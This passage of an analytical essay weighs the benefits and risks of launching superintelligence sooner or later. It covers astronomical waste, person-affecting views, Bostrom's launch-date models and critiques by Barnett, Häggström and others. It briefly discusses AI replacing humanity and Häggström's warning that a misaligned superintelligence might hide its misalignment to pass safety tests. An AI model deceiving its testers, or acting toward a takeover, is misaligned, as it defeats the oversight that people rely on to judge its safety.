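Natural disasters provide a small version of this argument. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and the fossil record suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 1,000 per century, or at most one in 100,000 per year. If superintelligence could protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, getting it a year earlier might raise humanity's chance of survival by as much as one part in 100,000. That could be 10,000 times as large as the one part in a billion that humanity gains from an extra year of starlight. For future people, the risks of waiting are therefore probably a stronger argument for speed than the wasted starlight.

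Man-made risks might make the argument much stronger. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind about nanotechnology in 1999. Suppose war or an engineered plague has a 0.1% chance each year of wiping everyone out, and a successful singularity would reduce that chance to zero. Hastening the singularity by a year would then justify up to about 0.1 percentage points of additional risk from the AI. But if faster progress also brings the new weapons forward by a year, humanity faces the same dangers sooner and gains nothing.

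Christiano made this point in 2014, in an Effective Altruism Forum essay about whether progress is good for the distant future. He argued that humanity creates nearly all the problems that could permanently change its prospects, so faster progress brings both the problems and the means of solving them, at almost the same rate. A commenter replied that some threats, such as asteroids and hostile aliens, come from outside. Christiano put the chance of these at less than 0.01% a year. He agreed that a year of extra progress was worth as much as removing one year of this outside risk, but thought it would take fewer resources to work on the outside risks directly. Reducing them by 1% next year would do about as much good as making the whole world progress 1% faster, and vastly more people are already working on progress.

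### Changing the direction

Christiano mainly argued that the speed of progress matters little in the long run because progress has to level off. An economy growing at 2% a year would become about 10^86 times as large in 10,000 years, far more than one modern world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Eventually people will have discovered nearly everything useful, and it will hardly matter to their descendants whether this happened in one century or the next. He imagined someone magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living in the nineteenth century would have been much better off, but afterwards the same things would have happened 100 years sooner.

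Christiano found this conclusion painful because he thought most people underestimate how much growth helps the next few generations. He considered faster AI progress "a huge boon for this generation's welfare", but thought it was probably more important to understand where AI was heading.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had drawn a similar distinction a year earlier, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). The paper separates the immediate benefits of a good act from two kinds of lasting effect. An act can speed up development, or it can change the course that development takes (its trajectory). If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mostly sped up development. The framers of the United States Constitution changed the trajectory, because a different group could easily have written a different document,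 and the Constitution is now very hard to alter.

Preventing extinction is an extreme way of changing the trajectory, but Beckstead argues that there are many other ways, such as improving the values or political systems that future people inherit. Bostrom had shown that the long-term future matters enormously but, according to Beckstead, not that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it.

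Under Ord's formulas, making a billion-year future permanently one millionth better is worth about as much as advancing progress by 1,000 years, assuming that life stays at a steady high level for most of that future. Ord adds the condition that nobody would have made the improvement later anyway. This condition is hard to meet, since an idea that seems permanent may be only a few decades ahead of its time. Preventing extinction meets it easily because nobody could reverse extinction later.

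In an email that Beckstead published with the essay, Bostrom replied that the worst trajectory changes, such as getting permanently stuck in a very bad state, already count as existential catastrophes. He also suspected that many good civilizations would eventually converge on something close to the best possible future. If he is right, small improvements now will make little difference in the long run, and survival is most of what matters. Beckstead thought nobody could be confident of this. He therefore saw more promise in broad work such as improving education, science and government, although he admitted that its effects on the distant future are very hard to predict.

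Both agree that speed itself is worth relatively little. For AI, the order in which parts of the field advance therefore matters more. Safety work and work that makes AI more powerful could both bring a singularity closer, but they might have opposite effects on whether it goes well.

### If AI replaced humanity

Bostrom's comparison is clearest for something like an asteroid, which would kill everyone and leave nobody to settle the stars. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects that AI is different. An AI system powerful enough to destroy humanity would presumably survive, and it could build its own civilization and spread through the galaxy. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died but would still leave the AI to settle the stars.

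If Barnett is right, the astronomical numbers appear on both sides and mostly cancel out. The choice then depends on whether AI would kill more of the people alive now than it would save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die during the wait. At the current death rate, about 620 million would die, which is still 7.6% of everyone alive.

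Many people find it obvious that a universe full of machines would be worth less than one full of people, which Barnett attributes to a prejudice about what minds are made of. His earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, points out that standard total utilitarianism, the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, counts any conscious being. Bostrom has warned of a future with amazing technology and nobody to experience it, like "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that sophisticated AI systems would probably be conscious, and that delay might only postpone their takeover.

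In the comments on Barnett's essay, David Denkenberger objected that the numbers would cancel only if the two futures were almost exactly equal in value. Most people think a universe run by AI would be worse and some think it would be better, but hardly anyone has a reason to think it would be equally good to within one part in a billion. Barnett answered that this assumed humans would keep control for billions of years if they avoided a takeover now. If they would lose control eventually anyway, preventing a takeover gains only a short period of human rule. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control at some point, but pointed out that even a very small chance of keeping it would leave the stakes astronomical.

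Denkenberger is right about the arithmetic. If 10^23 people were alive at any one time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^30 lives. Suppose preventing a takeover had a one-in-a-billion chance of securing human control for all that time, and a human future would be 1% better than an AI one. Preventing the takeover would then be worth an expected 10^19 lives, more than a billion times the current population. If the AI future were 1% better instead, the same calculation would favor the takeover by the same amount. The result depends on a judgment about which civilization would be better, and the size of the universe can't settle that. It also relies on a tiny probability of a vast benefit, and whether anyone should act on such probabilities is a separate dispute.

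Toby Tremlett raised the simpler problem that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail, the machines would stop, and humanity would have no successor. Bostrom's original comparison fully applies to that case. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, guessed that the chance of human extinction from any cause over the next ten years was only one in 10 million. But even if a delay removed only that risk, a billion-year future would justify waiting 100 years.

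Dylan Richardson doubted that AI systems would necessarily build a civilization. Their minds might be very strange, with experiences that start and stop with each task, or that consist mostly of suffering. He gave something like the first possibility a 50% chance, which he called a random guess. If he is even roughly right, many AI takeovers would leave the galaxy empty or worse, and Barnett's distinction between AI and an asteroid would apply only some of the time.

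Barnett's other main argument is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. He notes that experts can't agree on what a housing law will do over 20 years, and that nobody would start a war because of a calculation about the next billion years. He thinks anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the distant future has to show that the delay would make a lasting difference, which is the same test Ord applies to permanent improvements. Charlie Guthmann replied that some long-range predictions are easier than others. In his example, someone who learned five million years ago that humans were going to evolve couldn't have predicted cities or housing laws, but might well have guessed that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

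## Counting people alive today: deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe

On the person-affecting view, safety no longer overwhelmingly outweighs speed, because people who die while humanity waits for a safer singularity can't benefit from it. In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to balance the risk that people will die of old age against the risk that they will die in a catastrophe.

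He first supposed that nobody alive in 2003 would live long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then take about 40 years from each of roughly six billion people, a loss he put on the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but other causes could compete with it. He then argued that technological forecasts have a poor record, so it would be overconfident to put the chance of a singularity or a cure for aging within our lifetimes below about 1%. People who might live for an enormously long time have far more to lose, both from extinction and from dying a year before the cures arrive, and the second risk gives them a reason to hurry.

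The person-affecting view counts people alive today and future people who will exist whatever we do. Bostrom expected that hardly any future people would exist under both of two competing plans, because large decisions change who has children and when, and therefore who is born. In practice, then, the view counts mostly people alive today.

### How much safety a year of delay has to buy

About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, die each year. Suppose that a successful launch of superintelligence would immediately end nearly all deaths and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Waiting a year is then worthwhile for existing people if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

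Hastening the singularity by one day is good for existing people only if it raises the risk of catastrophe by less than about one in 48,000. If humanity's future could last a billion years, that threshold is about 7.5 million times the increase acceptable on the impersonal view. Barnett's views on which delays are worth accepting fit the same rate of risk per day.

The 0.75-point figure is slightly too high, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Let m be the share of people who die in a year, p the catastrophe risk now, and s the reduction in risk from waiting a year. Launching now kills an expected share p of existing people. Waiting kills m of them, and then p − s of the rest. Waiting is better if

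s > m × (1 − p) / (1 − m).

The higher the risk of catastrophe at launch, the less a year of delay has to reduce it to break even. With m at 0.75%, the break-even reduction is 0.68 percentage points if the risk is 10%, and 0.38 points if it is 50%.

The calculation also treats all deaths as equally bad. This is roughly right if superintelligence would give everyone another thousand years, since an 80-year-old and a child would lose about the same amount by missing it. But it is wrong if superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40 that the average person has left. People who died during the wait would then lose 20 years each, while the average person would lose 60 in a catastrophe. The break-even reduction would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.25.

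### A ten-year pause

In 2025, a blogger who had mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's book estimated whether a pause in AI development would save lives. The blogger guessed that AI would reach superintelligence in 40 years, with a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that a ten-year pause would halve that risk.

| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Years until superintelligence | 40 | 50 |
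| Deaths before then | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Catastrophe risk | 10% | 5% |
| Expected deaths from catastrophe | 0.8 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Total expected deaths | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

On these guesses, the pause adds 600 million ordinary deaths and prevents an expected 400 million deaths from catastrophe, for a net loss of 200 million lives. The 40-year forecast doesn't affect this result, because the 2.4 billion deaths in those years occur either way.

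The result reverses if the pause cuts the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points, since 7.5% of 8 billion is 600 million. (The threshold falls to 7.3 points after correcting for people the catastrophe would have killed anyway.) A pause that reduced the risk from 10% to 2% would therefore save lives. If the risk started at 5%, no ten-year pause could save lives on this count, even if it made the launch perfectly safe.

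Several commenters objected that the inputs were too uncertain to support any conclusion. One noted that 200 million is only about 6% of the total, so a tiny error could reverse the answer. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of the total is the same with or without a pause. The benefit of the pause would have to be 50% larger to offset the deaths from delay. But the general objection still holds, because nobody knows whether ten years of work would halve the risk, cut it by 90% or leave it unchanged.

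Another commenter thought the blogger should count years of life instead of deaths. Suppose a catastrophe is certain and a pause postpones it by ten years. By the blogger's method, the pause causes 600 million extra deaths, even though it gives people about 80 billion more years of life. The blogger accepted this result, but it seems to be a reason to change the method, since the total rises only because people born during the pause also die.

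The blogger also assumed that superintelligence would cure death immediately. A commenter asked what would happen if it only halved the death rate. Launching ten years earlier would then prevent 300 million ordinary deaths instead of 600 million, and the pause would save more lives (400 million).

After these exchanges, the blogger remained weakly against a pause but said that the main lesson was how uncertain the answer was.

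### Launching now or never

The simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 paper has only two options: launch superintelligence immediately, or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. (Bostrom gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of 73.) After a successful launch, the average would rise to 1,400 years. If the catastrophe risk is x, launching is better for life expectancy when

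(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

In general, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If the death rate is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so a life expectancy of 40 years makes m₀ 1/40, and one of 1,400 years makes m₁ 1/1,400. Bostrom also gives results for a case where superintelligence doesn't solve aging and people have only 60 years left after a launch.

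| Quality of life after launch | Break-even risk with 1,400 years left | Break-even risk with 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Some readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had chosen it only as an illustration. Raising it to a million years would increase the break-even risk only from 97.1% to 99.996%. The break-even risk depends much more on whether superintelligence would solve aging at all, although even a small chance of this has a large effect. With a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 60, the average would be 194 years and the break-even risk would be 79%.

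These figures are based on the assumption that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as valuable, although many people value distant years less than near ones. If the value of a life rose with the square root of its length, the break-even risk would be 83% with 1,400 years and 18% with 60 years. Bostrom's more detailed models include a milder version of this adjustment.

The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One reader worried that a small group might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If there is a 5% chance of this, and 1,400 years of servitude would be as bad as 1,400 good years would be good, the break-even risk of extinction falls from 97% to 87%. It falls by ten points rather than five because servitude replaces a good outcome with an equally bad one.

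Bostrom objects to comparing AI development to Russian roulette, since someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. He prefers his comparison to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who will probably die within months without it. If the patient would live six months without surgery and 20 years after a successful operation, the break-even risk is 97.5%, almost the same as for superintelligence. But the patient risks losing only six months, whereas the average person would risk losing four decades. The two gambles are nearly equivalent in an expected-value calculation because the ratios of life expectancy with and without the gamble are similar, but many people who would accept the surgery would refuse the gamble on superintelligence.

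Waiting can be better than launching now, even when the risk is below the break-even level of 97%. At a risk of 90%, launching now gives an average of 140 years of life and never launching gives 40, but waiting a year would be better than either if it cut the risk by a fifth of a percentage point.

Bostrom's constant death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is 0.75%, less than a third of that, because most people die late in life. This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on life expectancy, but it makes a short delay look worse than it is when the same rate is used to choose a launch date.

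### The future people it leaves out

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on Bostrom's paper that the person-affecting view was a terrible basis for decisions about humanity. He compared it to the attitude of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

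The comparison with a killer seems unfair, since the view gives equal weight to everyone alive. The point about earlier generations is stronger, but it depends on the size of the payoff. The gamble needs about a 3% chance of success if the payoff is 1,400 years, and no alchemist could honestly have claimed a chance that high. A far smaller chance would have been enough if the payoff were a billion years.

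Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where rival moral views share influence over a decision. He added that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted this, but said caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. He expected almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people went on to have happy lives.

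The blogger who calculated the effects of a pause had considered nearly the same case and reacted in the opposite way. If humanity were to become infertile in 200 years, and the last people would be happy, the blogger would not devote a career to preventing it. Another participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked most plainly. Low birth rates are weak evidence, since people who want no children may still want humanity to continue.

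Even a modest concern for future people makes the best delay considerably longer. One reader reworked a version of Bostrom's model in which the catastrophe risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. For people who care only about their own life expectancy, the best delay is eight months, which gives them another 1,120 years on average. If they would give up 10% of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, which would lower the catastrophe risk at launch from 19% to about 6% and still leave them 1,008 years on average.

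### What people want, and whether anyone has asked them

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to be happy, and many want the world not to end. He thought Bostrom's surgery analogy left out the patient's own wishes and put a social planner in charge of the operation.

Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. He suspects that these effects roughly cancel out. He agreed that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had put off. His reply about relatives is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to people's hopes for unborn descendants, who have no competing wish to save their elderly relatives.

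The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's risks. He imagines asking the average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 would be worth accepting for a life of 1,000 years. He expects the answer would not be 95%, 20% or even 1%, and that most people would think the question was crazy. He offers no survey to support this. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over as evidence that old people value staying alive. More than two thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But this is weak evidence of whether they would risk everyone's life for a chance of another thousand years.

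Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. In the earlier paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

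Doctors get informed consent from each patient, but Häggström recognizes that this rule doesn't extend easily to the whole world. Nobody could carry out a large project if everybody had a veto, and majority rule would leave the minority no way to opt out. He therefore argues for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He later suggested that approval by a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable minimum.

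Bostrom partly addresses this in his reply to Kulveit. He wrote that in medicine the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone else can still analyze the options to help the patient choose. Similarly, anyone can study the consequences of launching superintelligence without claiming the right to launch it. That is true, but the surgery analogy is persuasive partly because we imagine a patient who has agreed to the operation. It would be much less persuasive if the surgeon operated on a whole town because the average resident stood to gain.

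Supporters of speed can answer that a pause also affects people who haven't agreed to it. One participant in the discussion argued that forcibly preventing a medical breakthrough harms the sick, just as holding a gun to a surgeon's head harms the patient. Another replied that failing to provide a future cure is different from causing a death. A scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure hasn't harmed the people it would have saved. A government ban is more like holding the gun than retiring, but a government may also stop a surgeon whose operation might kill people outside the room.

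Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Counting only people alive today, the expected deaths from a 2% risk equal less than three years of ordinary deaths, so his limit is very cautious compared with Bostrom's 97%. Häggström does not give his own limit, but he thinks the present risk is well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new AI model. If 35 successive releases each had a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would more likely than not go extinct.

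### Who dies and who benefits

Bostrom says in a footnote that the catastrophe risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader of the paper concluded that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth accepting, then so is killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% another 1,400 years. Most people would find that trade monstrous. The reader added that anyone with even slight concern for future generations should think the original gamble is worse than the trade, because the surviving 3%, about 250 million people, could rebuild civilization.

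Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy up to that level of risk, and it leaves out many things that matter, including how the gains are distributed. He added that setting out to kill people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

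The first part of his reply is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the 97%. The moral difference he mentions gives less support, because launching a superintelligence would be a deliberate act by particular people who knew the risk, which is hard to describe as merely allowing progress.

An average can also hide who gets the longer lives. Suppose only a share f of people receive the treatments after a successful launch, while everyone else still has 40 years. Average life expectancy would be 40 + 1,360 × f, and the break-even risk would be

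1,360 × f / (40 + 1,360 × f).

The break-even risk is 77% if 10% of people get the treatments, and still 25% if only 1% do. By this measure, it would be worth taking a one-in-four chance of killing everyone to give one person in a hundred a very long life. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires benefited, a case one reader raised, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would benefit in his paper.

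He discusses differences in age, health and wealth. Someone with nine years left has less to lose than someone with 60. If a successful launch would give both of them 1,400 years, this difference hardly matters, because their break-even risks are 99.4% and 95.7%. If it would only add 20 years to each life, the break-even risks are 69% and 25%, so an old person and a young one could reasonably want opposite policies.

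Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The conclusion would change if living past about 70 added little to a person's life. The old would then gain little from a launch, while the young would risk losing the ordinary lifespan that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this idea. He thinks people value extra years less in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

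### Whether "never" is the alternative

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "now or never" is a false dichotomy, because humanity could take the time to make superintelligence safe and still enjoy its benefits later. They compare rushing ahead with jumping off a cliff because the altitude is uncomfortable, when there are other ways down the mountain.

Bostrom presents the two-way choice as a simplification, and most of his paper is about when to launch. But he worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. Officials might postpone the launch each time the date approached. The people in charge at any given time might also be fairly young and healthy, and so have a personal reason to wait a few more decades.

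Even a small chance that a pause becomes a permanent ban can matter. Suppose a ten-year pause would otherwise remove the catastrophe risk entirely. If the risk of catastrophe from launching today is 10%, the pause lowers average life expectancy when the chance of a permanent ban is above about 3.5%. If the risk is 50%, that chance would have to be above about 48%. Supporters of a pause therefore have good reason to say how it would end, unless they think catastrophe is very likely.

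Waiting could also become less harmful. A reader commenting on Bostrom's paper pointed out that the same arithmetic supports brain preservation, which offers a small chance of a very long life without endangering anyone else. Bostrom agreed that progress in preservation or anti-aging medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that current preservation methods work, but hardly anyone uses them. If everybody who died had a 20% chance of revival, a year's delay would be justified if it cut the catastrophe risk by about 0.6 percentage points, rather than 0.75.

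## Models of the best launch date

Most of Bostrom's 2026 paper is about how long to wait before launching superintelligence. Even a 97% catastrophe risk can look acceptable if the only alternative is never launching, but launching later is also an option and may be safer. In his basic model, the best plan is to wait until the catastrophe risk falls to a certain level, which depends heavily on how many people die each year in the meantime.

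### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's basic model keeps the death rates of the now-or-never model, m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. It adds two inputs:

- p₀ is the catastrophe risk of launching today.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105.

After t years the catastrophe risk is p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt). If the launch happens at that point, the average person can expect to live for another

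E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

years. The first term is the time the person expects to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best t, compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. While they wait, they die at the rate m₀, and each person who dies loses a 1 − p chance of 1/m₁ more years. Meanwhile the risk falls at the rate r × p, which gives the survivors a better chance of those same 1/m₁ years. They also get to live through the wait itself. The gains and losses are equal when

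m₀ × (1 − p) = r × p + m₁,

so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The numerator is the drop in the death rate that a successful launch would bring. The larger this drop, the more lives are lost by waiting, and the more risk is worth accepting. A larger r in the denominator means faster safety progress, which makes waiting more worthwhile and so lowers the acceptable risk. The m₀ in the denominator accounts for people who die during the wait but would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

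With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the risk at which it becomes best to launch, p*, is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6%. The best wait is ln(p₀/p*) / r, where p₀ is the starting risk and r is its continuous rate of decline. This gives 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If the risk starts at 10%, it is already below p*, so the best choice is to launch now.

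In the 20% case, launching immediately is almost as good as waiting eight months. Waiting a year would cut the risk by two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in the meantime, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. The eight-month wait therefore adds only about ten months to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting five years instead would reduce life expectancy by a little over 2%.

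The table shows how the answer changes with the speed of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 31.8% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
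| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety work achieves nothing, the formula gives the 97% of the now-or-never model. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is no reason to wait any longer. The longest waits come in between. However, a launch at the best time can still be very dangerous. One reader of Bostrom's paper, who had programmed the model, pointed to the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best plan is then to launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone. (The same reader found a misprint in the paper's main table. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years rather than 14.3.)

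This reader also worried that the launch would never come. Because the model counts only people alive at the time, it might give a three-year wait today and another three-year wait next year. Mostly this wouldn't happen, because the risk will have fallen by then and the remaining wait will be shorter. But each new calculation also counts the babies born since the last one, who have longer left to live and can wait longer, so the date could slip somewhat.

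### The death rate is too high for a short wait

The annual death rate of 2.5% that Bostrom uses gives the right life expectancy, but it is more than three times the actual 0.75%. At 2.5%, 22% of people now alive would die within ten years. The actual rate will rise as today's population ages, so the true share is probably 8% or 9%.

The death rate matters more than life expectancy when choosing a launch date, because the comparison of gains and losses above uses only the number of people who die during a short extra wait. If the death rate changes over time, the same formula still identifies the point where gains and losses balance, with m₀ as the rate at that point. For a delay of about a decade, a rate of 1% is probably reasonable.

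No one who commented on the paper seems to have raised this point. The last two rows below come from changing m₀ in Bostrom's formula, with the risk still falling by 10% a year.

| Yearly death rate | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait from 10% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% | 8.0% | 2.1 years | 8.6 years | 17.3 years |
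| 0.75% | 6.0% | 4.8 years | 11.4 years | 20.1 years |

If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to nearly nine years under the more realistic death rate. Compared with launching after eight months, the longer wait cuts the chance of killing everyone at launch from 18.6% to 8% and raises life expectancy by about 57 years, or 5%. For the longest waits in the table, even a death rate of 1% may be too low, because the people alive today will be much older by then.

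The correction doesn't support waiting indefinitely. If the risk starts at 5%, launching now is still best at all three death rates. The correction also matters less in Bostrom's more detailed models, where people have other reasons to be impatient.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three features to the basic model. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it. The risk falls by 10% a year, and the death rate is his original 2.5%.

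| Version of the model | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore makes a successful launch much less valuable relative to the life people already have, which is a reason to be more careful.

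If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait instead, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With life twice as good and a starting risk of 50%, adding the 3% discount rate shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best plan would be to wait about three and a half years, because people would want to make sure they survived to enjoy it.

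The last row allows for caution about gambling with one's life. Bostrom models this by raising a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, so that twice as many years are worth only 67% more. He takes the 0.74 from studies of how people value longer lives. Varying it across the range he considers plausible, from 0.65 to 0.85, changes the wait only from 8.4 years to between 7.7 and 9 years.

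When the model includes discounting and better lives but not caution, a death rate of 1% gives a best wait of 1.6 years if the starting risk is 20%, and 10.3 years if it is 50%. With Bostrom's original death rate, the waits are zero and 6.7 years. The error in the death rate therefore changes the wait by a few years here, rather than by most of a decade.

The old and the young would also choose different dates. In the basic model, with the risk falling by 10% a year, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year would want to launch once the risk fell to about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence would bring, and so would want to wait for as long as their death rate stayed that low. Bostrom's priority for the worst-off would move the best date toward the 80-year-old's choice, but he doesn't calculate how far.

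### Why Bostrom favors a late, short pause

In the models so far, safety improves at a constant rate and anyone can launch at any time. Bostrom's next model divides the future into a period before anyone has a system ready to launch and a period after. He expects safety work to go much faster at the start of the second period, because researchers will be able to examine the actual system, run it under restrictions and get its help with their research. He expects the work to slow later as they run out of easy improvements.

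In his main scenarios, once the system exists, the risk falls at these yearly rates:

- 70% for the first 0.3 years
- 25% for the next year
- 5% or 10% for the five years after that
- 2% from then on

The risk falls by 30% in the first 3.6 months, and the remaining risk falls by a quarter over the following year. A 50% risk would therefore fall to 26% after 1.3 years.

If the system were ready today and the middle rate were 5%, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when Bostrom assumed that progress would slow down. The conclusion that the pause should be short therefore comes mostly from his schedule, for which he has no data. If the risk instead fell by a steady 5% a year, the model (leaving out caution) would give no pause for a starting risk of 20% and nearly six years for 50%. However,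 correcting the death rate to 1% a year, again leaving out caution, still gives a best pause of 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%.

The schedule also gives a reason to reach the second period sooner. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year until then. If people could choose how fast to develop the system, the best plan would be to have it ready immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 95% instead, the best plan is not to speed up development, and to pause for four and a half years once the system is ready.

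This part of the paper supports hastening most directly. It assumes that developers could rush without making the system more dangerous and could still stop afterwards. A company that had beaten its rivals by hurrying might find it very hard to stop. Bostrom thinks the date when the system becomes ready is probably difficult to change by much, and that small changes to the pause matter more.

### Letting tests decide

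Nobody will know the true catastrophe risk when the system is ready. Bostrom therefore builds a version of the model in which the risk at that point is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. If the risk is then 30%, the system has a 30% chance of failing the test. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities and chooses whether to launch or keep waiting.

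When a system can be tested before launch, the best launch date depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, because waiting longer to remove the remaining risk isn't worth it for systems that look safe. The overall benefit is small, between 0.06% and 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very informative. He adds that they are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

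The tests also have to measure the real danger. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems passed as often as the safe ones, good results would not be evidence of safety, and anyone who relied on them would launch too early.

### If people stop dying so fast

With better medicine, fewer people would die during a pause, so a longer pause would be best. Bostrom considers a case where death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 once the system is ready, even before anyone launches it. In the scenario where it is ready today, with a middle rate of 5%, the best pause starting from a 50% risk rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people also discounted the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%, it would be 14.9 years. If death rates doubled instead, perhaps because of new weapons, the best pause starting from a 20% risk would fall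 from 1.3 years to about six and a half months.

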